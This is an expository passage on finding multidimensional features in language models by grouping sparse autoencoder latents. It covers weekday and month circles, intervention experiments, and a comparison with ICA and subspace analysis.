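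Many groups had ring scores with p-values below 0.05, but none reproduced the weekday, month or year circles from GPT-2. One of the groups below 0.05 responded to the beginnings of texts, often words starting with "E". The p-values compare a group's score with the scores of other groups, so about 5 percent of groups will fall below 0.05 even if none contains a real circle.

Setlur suspects that his sample of one million tokens was too small, or that the ready-made SAE was unsuitable. The second explanation is less convincing on its own, since Engels and colleagues also used a public SAE for GPT-2. The cone shape of the readout might also be a reason, because a loop around a cone can shrink to its tip, so tokens that activate the group only weakly can fill the hole in the ring. Setlur proposes selecting tokens that activate the latents strongly, which would remove points near the tip.

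A long-lived loop would be evidence against a shapeless cloud or a filled disc, but it wouldn't show that the order around the loop means anything. The method can also miss multidimensional features without a loop, such as a filled triangle. Setlur notes that his ring scores measure one dominant loop, so they may miss a shape with several loops, such as a torus.

### Whether the network uses the group

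Irreducibility is a purely statistical property, so even a perfect circle in the readout doesn't show whether or how the network uses the circle. For example, GPT-2 has a weekday circle but solves only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would get by guessing days at random. The circle might still help GPT-2 with other predictions.

Llama-3.1-8B represents weekdays and months in circles, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that it adds months using the same base-10 addition as for ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating around the circle. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model computes the sum in base 10 and converts it back to a circular representation in its late layers.

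Only interventions can show that a subspace matters to the output. In experiments on known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in small steps between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. They found these paths by running PCA on labelled prompts, so the resulting changes in output are evidence for the manifolds rather than for any particular group of latents. Testing a group requires intervening in the subspace that its latents define, as Engels and colleagues did with the weekday group in Mistral 7B.

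They also considered making interventions part of the definition. Let P be the projection onto a candidate subspace, M the rest of the network, and h a function that reads off the answer. The subspace would count as a representation for a task if, for every pair of prompts with activations x and x′,

h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

Replacing only the part of x inside the subspace must be enough to produce the other prompt's answer. The representation would be multidimensional if no one-dimensional subspace could do this. Engels and colleagues decided against this as their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts. Someone searching through thousands of unlabelled groups would have to guess what each group represents before choosing a task to test it on.

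## The weekday, month and year circles

The weekday circle is the best-studied feature that grouping has recovered from a flat SAE. Engels and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and tested whether moving an activation around the circle changed Mistral's answers. Work from 2026 corrected parts of their interpretation.

### Two searches and their yield

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the 1,000 groups from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, colouring the points in each plot by token. In three groups, the points formed a ring in calendar order, one for the days of the week, one for the months, and one for the years of the twentieth century.

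The researchers already knew what order to look for, so the separability and mixture indices are a useful partial check. In the combined ranking of all 1,000 groups, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The months' rank depends on how the indices are combined. A second scheme, which ranked the groups on each index separately and took the better position, put weekdays 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

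For Mistral 7B, they trained SAEs for layers 8, 16 and 24 but report clustering only for layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 groups and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. The Mistral rings also included related words. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

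The weekday group hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of neighbours each latent links to. The similarity threshold mattered more. A very low threshold merged all latents into one group and a very high one separated them all, but the weekday group survived over a fairly wide range in between. This test started from a group the researchers had already found, so it doesn't show which settings would be best for finding new ones.

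### Weekday and month arithmetic

To test whether a model uses its circle, the researchers gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and steps of one to seven days make 49 prompts, and the equivalent set for months has 144. The researchers took the day or month name with the highest logit, the score a model gives to a possible next token, as the model's answer.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
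|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

The interventions used the other two models because GPT-2 can't do the task. Neither model could solve the same problems when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

In the published lists of errors, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were one month too early. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers, by contrast, were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, whatever the correct answer was. A slightly misplaced position on an ordered scale would produce errors like Mistral's, but that scale could be a line or a circle.

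### Changing the starting day

Engels and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which overwrites part of a model's internal activity and checks whether the output changes accordingly:

1. Record the activation vector x at the starting day's token for every prompt, and compute the first five principal components, Wx.
2. Fit a "circular probe" P, a linear map from these five numbers to the day's ideal position on a circle. With the days numbered α = 0 to 6, the fit minimises Σ||PWx − (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))||².
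3. Choose a different starting day and write its ideal position into the two circle coordinates.
4. Set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts, and let the model finish its computation.

Step 4 removes other traces of the original day that later layers might use. The only information about the new day is its position on the circle, which comes from its label, not from running the model on that day.

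The researchers tried every alternative starting point for every question, which gave 294 cases for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost the same effect as patching the entire layer from a prompt with the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

Changing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. But this comparison is biased in favour of the circle, because replacing the five components left the rest of the vector unchanged, including any other traces of the original day.

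They also tested positions off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, using 100 angles and distances from 0 to 2 from the centre. They concluded from the map of answers that the angle encodes the starting day. An angle takes two coordinates to specify, so this supports a two-dimensional representation over a one-dimensional one.

These experiments show that a circle in the activations is enough to determine which starting day the model uses. They don't involve the SAE, because the circle came from a probe trained on prompts labeled with the day they contained.

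### Patching in the plane found by clustering

In a separate experiment, Engels and colleagues tested the plane defined by components 2 and 3 of the weekday group's readout in layer 8 of Mistral. The activations from the weekday questions formed a circle when projected onto this plane. The researchers then fitted a circular probe inside the plane and repeated the intervention.

They measured success by the original answer's logit minus the new answer's logit. For example, if the intervention changes "Two days from Monday" to start from Friday, the original answer is Wednesday and the new one is Sunday. A negative difference means that Sunday now has the higher logit, so the intervention worked. A difference of −2.01 makes the new answer about 7 times as likely as the original.

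| Probe fitted at layer 8 of Mistral | Average logit difference at layer 8 | Average logit difference at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the five principal components of the task prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the plane found by clustering | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, a probe in the plane found by clustering worked nearly as well as a probe in the plane fitted directly to the task. When the researchers applied both probes to layer 6 without refitting them, only the one in the clustering plane still worked.

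The layer 8 probe probably erased the starting day at layer 6 without replacing it, which would explain the average logit difference of 0.029. If the intervention had no effect, the original answer would normally have the higher logit. If it erased the original day but wrote the new one in directions the model doesn't use, the logits would depend only on the number of days to add. The experiment includes every pair of starting days in both directions, so the differences would cancel and the average would be zero.

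Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature than the probe. The training data could also explain the result, since the SAE was trained on over a billion tokens of varied text, while the five components came from 49 nearly identical prompts and partly reflected the number of days to add. A probe fitted to weekday names in ordinary text might transfer between layers just as well.

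Clustering therefore produced the group and the candidate plane, but the researchers chose this group from about 2,000 and picked the components that showed the ring most clearly. The labels determined where each day lay within the plane. The result is good evidence that clustering can find a plane that Mistral uses. However, the test covered only one group, one layer and one task, and there was no equivalent test for the months or any of the GPT-2 circles.

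### What the model does with the starting day

A model could read the starting day from a circle but do the addition some other way than by rotating around it. Engels and colleagues thought rotation was possible. In layer 25 of Mistral, they took the last token's activations and subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each predict separately. The remainder formed a clear circle of answers, which some rotation-based algorithms would produce.

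*Arithmetic in the Wild*, which found ordinary base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B, used the same kind of circular probe to look for the circle at each stage. The starting day or month lay on a circle at its own token throughout the layers. At the last token, the answers reliably formed a circle only in layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs at layer 18.

Patching showed that layer 18 contained the ordinary sum instead. Activity from "6+8=" made Llama answer a question about months with February, the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. In the other direction, activity from "six months after August" made Llama answer an addition prompt with 14. Transfers in this direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases. When Llama had answered the month question incorrectly, the transferred sum was still correct 63 percent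 of the time, which means many of its errors arose in converting the sum back to a month.

This is compatible with the earlier patching results, since moving the starting day around the circle would change the number that enters the sum. But it weakens the claim that the circle is the unit the model calculates with. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to the Llama 3 8B that Engels and colleagues tested, but Mistral might use a different method.

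### Are there meaningful points between the days?

Most points in the original circles clustered at the named days and months, with little between them. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether Mistral could represent intermediate times. They gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified day names. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

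This seemed to provide the meaningful points between the days that Olah suggested would favour a single multidimensional feature. However, the evidence was a plot, with no test of whether Mistral used these small shifts.

Gupta and colleagues ran that test on Llama-3.1-8B in October 2026. Explicit clock times caused the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle represented time continuously, midnight would lie about halfway between two days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

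They then intervened on prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, based on the difference between "late" and "early", moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday circle.

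Points between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring by 21 to 27 percent, but they mostly stayed in line with one of the two days.

Weekday activations look much messier in ordinary text. Across 32,799 excerpts, the points for a given day were spread out by 0.65 times the ring's radius, enough to fill much of the space between days. The researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each weekday, and subtracted their average activation. This reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it, so seven separate clusters can look like a blurred ring when many excerpts are plotted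 together.

These results are evidence against a continuous weekday feature in Llama, though Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the time-of-day test in Mistral. Seven separate points in calendar order still lie in a plane, so the group of latents still helps recover their arrangement. But continuity is no longer evidence against the possibility that the circle consists of seven correlated one-dimensional features.

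### Steering along the ring in Llama

If a model uses the order of the days around the circle, steering along the circle should change its output from one day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues found this in the steering experiments described earlier, using a weekday circle based on 420 prompts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities changed smoothly from each day to the next.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving activations along a curve with moving them in a straight line. They averaged the layer 28 activations of all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved from one day to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line.

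Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. The straight path skipped the days in between, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words had a higher combined probability than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* includes an interactive version of the comparison.

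To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities, then added up how far the outputs were from that curve along each path. A lower total means the outputs stayed closer to those the model produces without intervention.

| Path in Llama-3.1-8B | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 |

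Part of this advantage is built into the method. Unlike the straight line, the curve passes through the average activation for every day along the way, so it should produce those days in order.

A reverse test avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, without requiring them to follow the fitted curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For months, the values were 0.75 and 0.32. This is better evidence that the curved arrangement itself affects the output.

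The smooth transitions also depend on the layer. Layer 28 is near the end of this 32-layer model, where activations translate fairly directly into output probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but moved the starting day at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

They measured this unevenness in three models, using ordinary sentences that mention a weekday. In Llama, a small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They interpret the stable regions as seven discrete states, but note that researchers don't yet understand what causes such regions.

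All these steering experiments located the ring with labelled prompts, so they don't test whether clustering SAE latents would have found it.

### Years

Years don't repeat as weekdays and months do, so a ring is a less natural shape for them. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years in Llama-3.1-8B as a helix, based on 199 prompts that each gave a year as the date. A helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis, so a two-dimensional plot can hide the direction in which the years advance. The earlier finding that some SAE latents follow the year's final digit while others follow the decade also suggests more structure than a single ring.

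Their steering test for years was coarser than the one for days. They tracked the probabilities of only five tokens, "17" to "21", so the test could not show whether the model moved through individual years in order.

The forum study of calendar latents in GPT-2 directly examined the decoder vectors of latents selected by the texts on which they fired most strongly. Latents for the same weekday pointed in similar directions in SAEs of different sizes. Only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years. Most other year latents fired on ranges of years or on the beginnings and ends of decades.

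PCA on the single-year latents alone ordered only a few years of the twenty-first century. Adding the latents for ranges of years produced a curve with the years in calendar order. When latents with no direct connection to calendar years were projected onto the same plane, their angles roughly matched their historical periods. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. But the latents for "medieval" and "fascism" landed at about the same date, and the one for "knight" landed much earlier.

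The labelled examples were chosen by hand, so the accuracy of this timeline is unknown. If the pattern holds more generally, latents for people and events share directions with the latents for years. A group could then span the correct plane for years without containing every latent that uses that plane.

### Why the searches found so few features

Engels and colleagues found three interpretable rings in GPT-2 and two in Mistral, and they were unsure why there were not more. They give four possible explanations:

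- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups.
- Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may be too weak to find some features.
- There may not be many such features.

The first is plausible because so many unexplained groups scored higher than the months. In two of the top-scoring groups, which fired on "such" and "B", a point's position seemed to depend partly on the next token. This pattern is hard to notice in a plot coloured only by the current token.

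The colours in Llama-3.1-8B fit the second explanation. Bhalla and colleagues describe them as lying on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that needs three dimensions. One could easily miss such a shape in plots of two components at a time.

The best evidence for the third is that Ising couplings recovered groups in Llama unrelated to the calendar, such as the one for colours. But nobody has run that method and decoder clustering on the same dictionary and counted what each finds. Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from combining the two kinds of evidence, for example by linking latents by the higher of their cosine and Jaccard similarities.

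Incomplete inspection may also have contributed, since the researchers did not look at about half of the GPT-2 groups or a quarter of the Mistral groups, and they reported results for only one layer of each model. The fourth explanation remains open because there is no list of a language model's true features, so nobody can count the ones a search has missed.

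## Comparison with running ICA and then grouping

Signal processing researchers faced a similar grouping problem decades before SAEs. For example, when several microphones record a party, each recording mixes all the voices. People in the same conversation respond to one another, but separate conversations are independent, so each conversation is one source with several dimensions. A common way to recover such sources is to run ICA, which returns one-dimensional components, and then group them. This resembles training a flat SAE and grouping its latents. For ICA, a theorem gives conditions under which these two steps recover the sources.

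### Independent groups of sources

The underlying model is independent subspace analysis (ISA):

x = As, with s = (s¹, s², …, sᴹ)

Each sᵐ is a source with one or more coordinates. The sources are independent of one another, but the coordinates within a source may depend on each other. An unknown invertible matrix A mixes the sources into x, and the task is to recover them from samples of x alone. If every source has a single coordinate, this is ordinary ICA.

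*Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) proposed this generalization and applied it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components* (Lahat and Jutten) traces the idea of separating subspaces through ICA to a 1995 paper by De Lathauwer and colleagues on extracting a fetus's heartbeat.

The data determine the subspace of each source but not the axes inside it, because rotating the axes and adjusting A to match gives the same x. The same was true of the toy circle, where the data determined the plane but any rotation of the decoder vectors within it fitted equally well.

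ISA methods usually begin by whitening x, which makes its coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Only a rotation then remains to be found. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, write the quantity to minimise over rotations as

I(all coordinates) − Σ I(coordinates within source m)

where I is mutual information. The first term is what ICA minimises. The sum rewards dependence within groups. The two-step recipe minimises the first term alone, then keeps the coordinates fixed and sorts them into groups that make the sum as large as possible. It could miss the best solution, because the rotation that is best for the first term need not be best for the whole expression. Cardoso observed in numerical experiments that the recipe often works anyway.

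### When sorting the components is enough

In 2006, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that under certain conditions an ISA solution is a reordering of the ICA solution:

W_ISA = P · W_ICA

Here each W is a matrix that recovers coordinates from the whitened data, and P only changes their order. The theorem requires every source u to satisfy

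H(Σ wᵢuᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢ²H(uᵢ) for all weights with Σ wᵢ² = 1

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. Mixing a source's own coordinates must never give a variable with less entropy than the weighted average of theirs. Two kinds of source meet this requirement:

- **Spherical sources**, whose distribution looks the same after any rotation. Sources with elliptical symmetry also qualify, because rescaling turns them into spherical ones.
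- **Two-dimensional sources that a 90-degree turn leaves unchanged.** The requirement then holds for a suitable choice of axes, which is enough because the axes within a source are arbitrary.

All directions within a spherical source have the same entropy, so rotating the axes within it doesn't change the total entropy that ICA minimizes. Mixing the source with an independent one never lowers that total, so at least one minimum keeps the sources separate.

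These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a later paper, *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz call it an open question which sources satisfy the theorem. They value the two-step approach mainly because ICA can handle many more dimensions than direct ISA methods.

### The circle as a source

Points spread evenly around a unit circle have coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which are uncorrelated, so a method that uses only the correlation between them cannot detect that they belong together. But cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so their squares have a correlation of −1. The grouping step has to detect this kind of dependence.

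The calculation changes if the feature is absent from most tokens, as weekdays are. Suppose the circle is present on a share p of tokens and both coordinates are zero on the rest. The correlation between the squares is then

(1 − 2p) / (3 − 2p)

| Share of tokens with the feature | Correlation between the squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 |

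For a rare feature, the main sign of dependence is that both coordinates are nonzero on the same tokens. At p = 0.5, the two effects cancel and the squares are uncorrelated, although the coordinates are still dependent. Mutual information would detect the dependence at every value of p.

A positive correlation also doesn't show that a feature is irreducible. Latitude and longitude, the earlier example of a separable feature, might be independent of each other on place names and absent from all other tokens. Over the whole text, their squares would be positively correlated too, and ISA would treat them as one source.

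The 90-degree condition can be checked for calendar features, which Szabó and colleagues do not discuss. Twelve equally common months at the corners of a regular dodecagon are 30 degrees apart, so a 90-degree turn moves each month three places and leaves the arrangement unchanged. Seven evenly spaced weekdays are 51.4 degrees apart, so they fail the condition because a 90-degree turn moves each day 1.75 places. The theorem also assumes continuous distributions, so each month would need to be a small round cloud instead of a single point.

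ICA may still work on the weekdays even though they don't meet a sufficient condition. Along any direction in the plane, the seven points' coordinates have the same average second and fourth powers as those of a complete circle, so an ICA method that relies on these averages can't distinguish the seven points from a circle.

A bigger obstacle may be the component that all days share. If that component varies with the feature's strength, the feature forms a cone in three dimensions. A cone is neither spherical nor two-dimensional, so neither condition applies.

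### How the steps differ

| Step | ICA, then grouping | Flat SAE, then grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | At most one per dimension | Usually many per dimension |
| Training objective | Independent components | Accurate reconstruction from few active latents |
| Values of a unit | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Units for a circle centred on zero | 2 | At least 3, often more |
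| Evidence for grouping | Statistical dependence | Co-activation, decoder directions or both |

The most basic difference is the number of units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, notes that classical ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions, whereas researchers expect a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions.

In a synthetic test in Engels's forum post *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, the data combined 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, with about 16 present in each data point. ICA could return at most 200 components, enough for only 100 separate planes. An SAE with 12,800 latents learned decoder vectors that lay almost entirely within the circles' planes, although it recovered only about half of the variance.

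The objectives of SAEs and ICA differ less than they seem to, because ICA methods look for non-Gaussian directions and a rare feature has a very non-Gaussian distribution, with most values near zero and a few far away. But independence is a stronger assumption than sparsity. Weekdays and months are both rare, and they tend to appear in the same passages. An SAE can represent both without assuming independence, whereas ISA would, strictly speaking, have to put them in one source.

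Signed components are more economical for a circle, since one component can cover both ends of an axis. They can also hide a relationship that one-sided latents reveal. Póczos and colleagues warn that dependence between pairs is sometimes not enough to recover a source. The earlier tetrahedron is an example, with its four equally common points at

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

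Any two of the three coordinates are independent, but their product always equals the third. If ICA returned these coordinates, a grouping step that compares pairs would find no dependence. In an SAE with one latent for each corner, no two latents would fire together, so the same step would find that every pair is mutually exclusive.

### Which grouping procedure is closer to ISA?

This recipe has no counterpart to clustering by decoder vectors. After whitening, the directions that ICA finds are all at right angles, so every pair has a cosine similarity of zero. Undoing the whitening changes the angles, but the ISA model does not link the new angles to the grouping.

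Grouping by co-activation is much closer to running ICA and then grouping. Póczos and colleagues treat each ICA component as a point in a graph, weight the links by estimated mutual information, and cluster the graph. Co-activation methods follow the same steps with SAE latents, but most record only whether a latent fires, not how strongly.

Their procedure doesn't require the dimension of each source in advance. In a simulation with ten hidden sources of two to five dimensions each (30 dimensions in total), it recovered the shapes of the sources from 30,000 samples. They also applied it to 4,800 computer-generated images of faces, with the number of component groups set to four. The groups corresponded mostly to mouths, eyebrows, facial profiles and eyes. The simulated sources were independent by construction, so the simulation doesn't show how the procedure would handle related features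 such as days and months.

Unlike pairwise mutual information, Ising couplings account for the other latents, including those for topics that unrelated features share.

The separability index minimises mutual information over rotations, so it amounts to the ISA criterion applied to one group after clustering. Engels and colleagues calculate it only on tokens where the group fires, so two features that merely appear on the same tokens can still count as separable.

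The index is computed without whitening the readout first, so it can be misleading. Suppose a group contains two independent, non-Gaussian features whose directions are 60 degrees apart. No rotation makes the coordinates independent, because any two perpendicular axes pick up a mixture of the features. The index therefore stays above zero, and the group looks less separable than it is. ICA would remove the overlap by whitening and then separate the features.

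### Do SAEs have a separation theorem?

The closest result for flat SAEs is the subspace recovery theorem of Bhalla and colleagues. It applies to a manifold in a subspace of k dimensions and has three conditions:

- Exactly k decoder vectors in the dictionary span the subspace.
- The coherence μ, meaning the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors, is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs the manifold to within an error λ.

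An idealized sparse coding procedure that uses this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

The coherence limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for a three-dimensional subspace. Random directions would easily meet both limits, since the largest absolute cosine similarity among 65,536 of them in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.1. But in the trained Mistral SAE of the same size, Engels and colleagues found thousands of latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, which is above both limits.

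Tiling a plane always breaks the condition. Among any three vectors in a plane, two lie along lines at most 60 degrees apart, so their absolute cosine similarity is at least 0.5. The theorem therefore applies to a plane only if the plane contains at most two decoder vectors. The seven latents of the ideal week exceed the limit, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 between neighbouring days.

The proof also uses orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's trained encoder. This procedure repeatedly adds the decoder vector that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed. Because it can use negative coefficients, it needs only two vectors to reconstruct a circle centred on zero, whereas an SAE needs at least three.

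Even where it applies, the theorem shows only that a sparse code will use a suitable set of latents if one exists. The ISA separation theorem, by contrast, concerns what the ICA objective produces. Dalili and Mahdavi's result, described earlier, is evidence against a similar guarantee for SAEs with the classic penalty, because adding directions to a basis lowers the SAE's total loss.

Grouping requires each decoder vector to lie in the subspace of a single feature, so that the latents only need sorting, but it doesn't require capture. Tiling can meet this requirement. A theorem guaranteeing that decoder vectors meet it would be a closer counterpart to the separation theorem. In the tests with 2 and with 1,600 synthetic circles, decoder vectors did lie almost entirely in single planes, but those circles occurred independently or never together. In language models, Bhalla and colleagues found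 latents that respond to several things at once, which sorting cannot fix.

### Learning the groups and the units together

The alternative to running ICA and then grouping is to build the groups into the estimation from the start. Lahat and Jutten tested this in 2014 on simulated data from six related mixtures, each containing three sources with one, four and five dimensions. One version of their algorithm used the correct dimensions. The other treated all ten coordinates as separate sources, and the researchers then sorted these into the correct groups.

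| Dimensions of the source | Average error, joint estimation | Average error, separation then grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0029 | 0.0058 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 |

Joint estimation roughly halved the error. The two-step version had the correct grouping, so its extra error must come from ignoring the groups during separation. But the joint method also had the correct dimensions, which nobody knows for a language model. The data were Gaussian, and the method relied on links between the six mixtures, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ICA on a single set of activations.

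Szabó and colleagues, however, report that in earlier computer studies, general ISA methods were no more efficient than ICA followed by sorting, and sometimes gave worse results. A joint method has a better objective but a harder search problem, so either approach can work better in practice.

In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels describes spending about three months with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann trying to learn the groups while training an SAE. They divided the latents into groups of fixed size and penalised the Euclidean length of each group's code instead of the sum of its entries. Two latents firing at 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they share a group and 7 if they don't, so the penalty favours grouping latents that fire together.

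On the synthetic circles, each group of two latents settled in one plane, but at first both latents learned the same direction. Duplicating a direction lowers the penalty without representing anything new, because splitting an activation of 1 into two halves reduces its contribution from 1 to 0.71. An extra term in the loss made the two directions perpendicular. However, the SAE still learned several groups for each plane, so the redundancy had moved from latents to groups. The researchers never really solved this problem.

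Training also could not correct a bad grouping when Engels started from a solution with the vectors shuffled between groups. Two latents that belong together lower the penalty once they share a group, but nothing moves them into the same group beforehand. A clustering step after training avoids this problem because it can compare all the latents at once.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, a group SAE reconstructed activations slightly better than an ordinary SAE at the same sparsity. Both SAEs needed many latents to span the weekday and month planes. Of the 25 latents most active on month names, about half shared a group with at least one of the others. Engels thought clustering an ordinary SAE might have found the same structures.

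Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) has more encouraging results. Each group has several coordinates, and for each token the encoder keeps only the groups with the largest codes. Individual coordinates have no sparsity penalty, so an active group can use all its dimensions without an extra sparsity penalty. A separate penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group.

They prove that this removes the incentive to spread a feature over several groups in an idealized case. This case assumes that the data contain a single feature whose points fill a sphere evenly, that only one group may be active at a time, and that the penalty is not too large. Every optimal solution then sends almost all points to the same group, which spans the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't extend to several overlapping features.

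For GPT-2, they trained a SASA with 4,096 groups of six dimensions and compared it with three flat designs that had the same number of decoder vectors.

| Measure | SASA | Best flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance preserved after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Contribution of other units when a concept's main units fall short (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a concept family, such as the particular weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
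| Accuracy of automatic descriptions in predicting when a unit is active | 83.2% | 88.4% |

In Mistral 7B, the main SASA group for months contained a complete ring in calendar order. Removing the activation's component in the selected month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name in suitable prompts from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing other groups' subspaces had little effect.

These comparisons don't show that SASA is better than clustering a flat SAE. To test how well each method identifies members of a family, Dalili and Mahdavi chose one SASA group or up to six flat SAE latents, based on how well they detected the family as a whole. In a flat SAE, this probably favours general latents that fire on every weekday and so reveal little about which day it is. A clustering procedure would try to add the latents for individual days.

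Learning the groups during training doesn't guarantee one feature per group either. One six-dimensional group in the GPT-2 SASA responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region.

### ICA on language models

Early studies that applied ICA to language models did not find it more interpretable than SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) attributes this partly to software that works poorly on language model activations. When ICA was run on one million activations from each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, only two layers passed a standard convergence test. Scaling every activation vector to length 1 and allowing a few unstable components raised this to ten.

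They also fitted ICA to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, then asked expert annotators to label 50 random components from each of the three models. The annotators were highly confident in their labels for 127 of the 150 components. The components were also competitive with public SAEs at predicting a concept from a small number of units. When the number of components was small or moderate, the components did better than the SAEs in interventions meant to affect one concept without affecting others.

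Liu and Han also measured how non-Gaussian the directions were. SAE decoder vectors were more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training doesn't aim for this, and ICA components were even more non-Gaussian. This supports the idea that the two methods find related structure. Barez and colleagues conclude that it remains open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or has substantial room for improvement.

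*ICA Lens* runs ICA, the first step of the older method, but doesn't group the resulting components. Annotators labelled each component separately, sometimes giving its positive and negative sides different labels. The results therefore don't show whether ICA followed by grouping would recover the weekday circle.

Adding the grouping step would take relatively little compute. GPT-2 small has at most 768 ICA components per layer, which form 294,528 pairs, compared with about 300 million for an SAE with 25,000 latents. The small number of components is also the main reason to doubt that grouping them would work well. If a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, most features can't have their own components, and a component that mixes several features can't be assigned to just one of them.

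## False merges and missed groupings

A grouping procedure can make a false merge, where one group contains latents of different features, or miss a grouping, where latents of one feature are in separate groups or in none. A single group can have both faults, and settings that reduce one often increase the other. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers must infer most of these errors from a group's readout.

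Grouping cannot recover a feature if the SAE learned no latents for it. Michaud and colleagues warn that this may happen to rarer features when an SAE divides a common feature more finely instead of learning them.

### Chains of similar latents

When a method groups latents by connected components, a single link is enough to merge two groups. Suppose two features have 10 latents each, which gives 100 pairs with one latent from each feature. If each pair independently had a 1 percent chance of exceeding the similarity threshold, the two groups would merge 63 percent of the time. Groups can also merge through a chain of similar latents. Latents for "Sunday", "Sunday church services", "churches" and "stone buildings" might each resemble the next, although the first and last are unrelated.

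Chaining also makes the method work on a circle, where it connects Monday to Thursday through the days between. The readout helps distinguish such a ring from a chain of unrelated latents. The ring needs few dimensions however many latents it has, while the chain needs more as it grows, and its different principal components separate different sets of tokens.

One way to check for a false merge is to look for a link whose removal splits the group in two. Two features joined by one stray link would split this way. An ideal days-of-the-week group would not, because its seven links form a closed ring. A single feature arranged along a line, such as temperature, can also have such links, so a split justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an error.

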